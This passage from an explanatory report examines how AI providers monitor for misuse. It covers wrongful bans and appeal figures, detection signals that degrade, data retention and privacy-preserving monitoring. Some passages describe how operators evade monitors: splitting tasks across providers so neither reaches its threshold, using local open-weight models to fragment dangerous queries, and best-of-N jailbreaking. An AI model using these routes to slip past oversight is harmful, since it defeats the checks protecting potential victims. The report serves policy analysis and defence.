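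Verification has limits. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the measures as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, which is presumably why OpenAI requires passkeys. Verification also excludes some honest people. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reduce refusals only for Red customers, so an independent researcher gets the same safeguards on those models as an unverified user. In biology, confirming that someone works at a real institute doesn't show what the institute will do with the results.

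### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic's transparency reports give the best public figures on how often a provider reverses its bans.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
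| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, people appealed 3.5% of bans, about the same share as in the previous six months, but their appeals succeeded about three times as often. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was making more mistakes as it banned more accounts. It may also have become more lenient, or started accepting evidence such as identity documents that it hadn't asked for before.

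Probably at least 42,000 innocent people lost accounts, since that many bans were overturned, but the total is very uncertain. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than someone who opened 500 accounts to resell them.

One mistaken suspension can disrupt a whole company. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended all of a financial technology company's accounts, more than 60 in total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the company received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent reason for the suspension was a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026)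 classes the case as an AI incident because employees lost access to important workflows and data.

A ban can also reach beyond the AI service. In November 2026, a developer lost a whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called this "a mistake on our part" and blamed its anti-hijacking systems, not anything the developer had done with AI. Google added that misusing Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, and only after a warning. But in February 2026, Google's guidelines for the Gemini API allowed it to cut off access to other Google services for serious violations.

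Some groups may lose accounts more often than others. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the cause. Complaints like these can't establish a rate, and Anthropic doesn't break down its published totals for bans and appeals by country. A provider could publish that breakdown without revealing how it detects misuse, and the figures would show whether its signals work worse in some places.

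A count of mistaken bans based on appeals leaves out anyone who couldn't appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which someone who has lost access to the account's email address may be unable to do.

### When dangerous behaviour becomes ordinary

A signal can also lose precision gradually as ordinary customers adopt the behaviour it detects. Suppose a provider with the same 10 million accounts looks for agents that work unattended for more than six hours.

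| | Early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing accounts that show the signal | 60% | 90% |
| Innocent accounts that show it | 0.1% | 15% |
| Real cases flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 10,000 | About 1.5 million |
| Precision | 5.7% | 0.06% |

The signal now catches more of the operators, but long unattended runs no longer distinguish them from other customers. The numbers are invented, but some customers believe they have been wrongly flagged in this way. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes being suspended after running several coding sessions at once and suspects that Google's system mistook this for a bot. Google's reasons aren't public, so the user may be wrong.

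Investigators used to see a complex, well-run attack as a sign that a state or a large criminal group was behind it, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

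In this case the behaviour spread among attackers, so it is still a sign of an attack but is less useful for identifying who is behind it. A provider that gave its investigators only the most sophisticated cases, assuming those came from the most dangerous people, would now choose badly. Similarly, the median account among the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago this breadth might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation.

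Guru and colleagues expect the riskiest techniques to become common too, so they are developing signals for how an agent conducts an attack, such as when it changes direction after a setback. These signals may work for a while, but honest security teams also use agents and will presumably come to use them in much the same way. Evidence that the target hasn't agreed to the test should stay useful for longer, because unauthorised access will be no more innocent when agents are common.

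### Work that no single provider sees

A provider with a precise signal can still miss a case because part of the work happened elsewhere. In the invented break-in that scored 18 points, suppose each provider investigates at 12 points. If the operator gives the first four tasks to one company's model and the last two to another's, the scores are 8 and 10, and neither company investigates. An operator may divide the record without intending to. The life-sciences relay platform divided it by sending refused requests to a competitor because its customers wanted answers.

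Resellers can cause the opposite problem by mixing many people's work into one record. A provider that scores the whole account may then combine steps taken by unrelated customers and mistake them for an attack.

Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the prompts. A privately run model can also do the incriminating part of a job. For example, it can split up a dangerous question, as in the covert misuse that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, so that the provider of a better-protected model sees only the pieces.

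This also makes success hard to measure. If a provider detects less misuse each month, operators may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Evidence from victims and published propaganda may show that the operators are still active, but someone examining a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did.

### What providers keep

Even on its own platform, a provider can compare requests only if it has kept them. As of late 2026, retention rules differ between companies and often between models from the same company.

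| Service | What the company normally keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API (February 2026) | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier flags them | Up to 90 days |
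| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |

Rules on logging and retention have many exceptions. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs, but it can withdraw this option for particular models. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, even under zero data retention. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the logging of flagged prompts. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get temporary zero data retention on the Fable models, and Anthropic's older models keep their existing terms.

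Verified users often give up some privacy to get fewer refusals. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. On Google Cloud, the stricter logging applies to recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when customers use them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

### The case for records and the case against

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Checks on single requests might block most of the variations without linking them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard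 to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Keeping records for 30 days is enough for an attack that takes an afternoon, but not for slow misuse. Someone who sends one suspicious request every 12 days never has more than three of them on record at once. Deleting the records also stops a provider from checking a newly discovered signal against last year's traffic.

The case against keeping records is that most of them concern innocent people. Privacy advocates usually argue for data minimisation, a principle in EU data protection law that a company should keep only the data it needs. Keeping less data leaves less for thieves to steal or governments to demand. The risk of government demands is real, since Anthropic's transparency reports cover official requests for data that may include the content of conversations. Some business customers have also raised objections with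 Anthropic, because their rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and because each new holder of their data means changing contracts and notifying their own customers.

Anthropic tried to answer these objections by limiting access. By default, its staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Many customers still found the rule hard to accept.

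Both companies have since turned to a technical compromise. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Its automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic then developed a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November.

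The two systems differ in who learns about a flag. Anthropic's creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's own security team to investigate. This works well when someone has stolen a bank's key, because the bank can tell whether the activity is its own. If the customer is dishonest, however, the Safety Case warns the suspect, although a company that passed Anthropic's eligibility checks is less likely to be dishonest. In OpenAI's system, OpenAI also receives the category and severity of the activity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

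Neither arrangement lets the provider's staff read flagged content, which makes false alarms harder to resolve. Anthropic itself says that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under OpenAI's system, a wrongly flagged customer can share the relevant content in an appeal, but a law firm may be unable to do so without breaching a client's confidence. It is also unclear how well these systems can link accounts belonging to different customers, whose records may be stored separately under separate keys. Neither company seems to have published coverage or false positive rates for its system, so outsiders can't tell how much the added privacy reduces detection.
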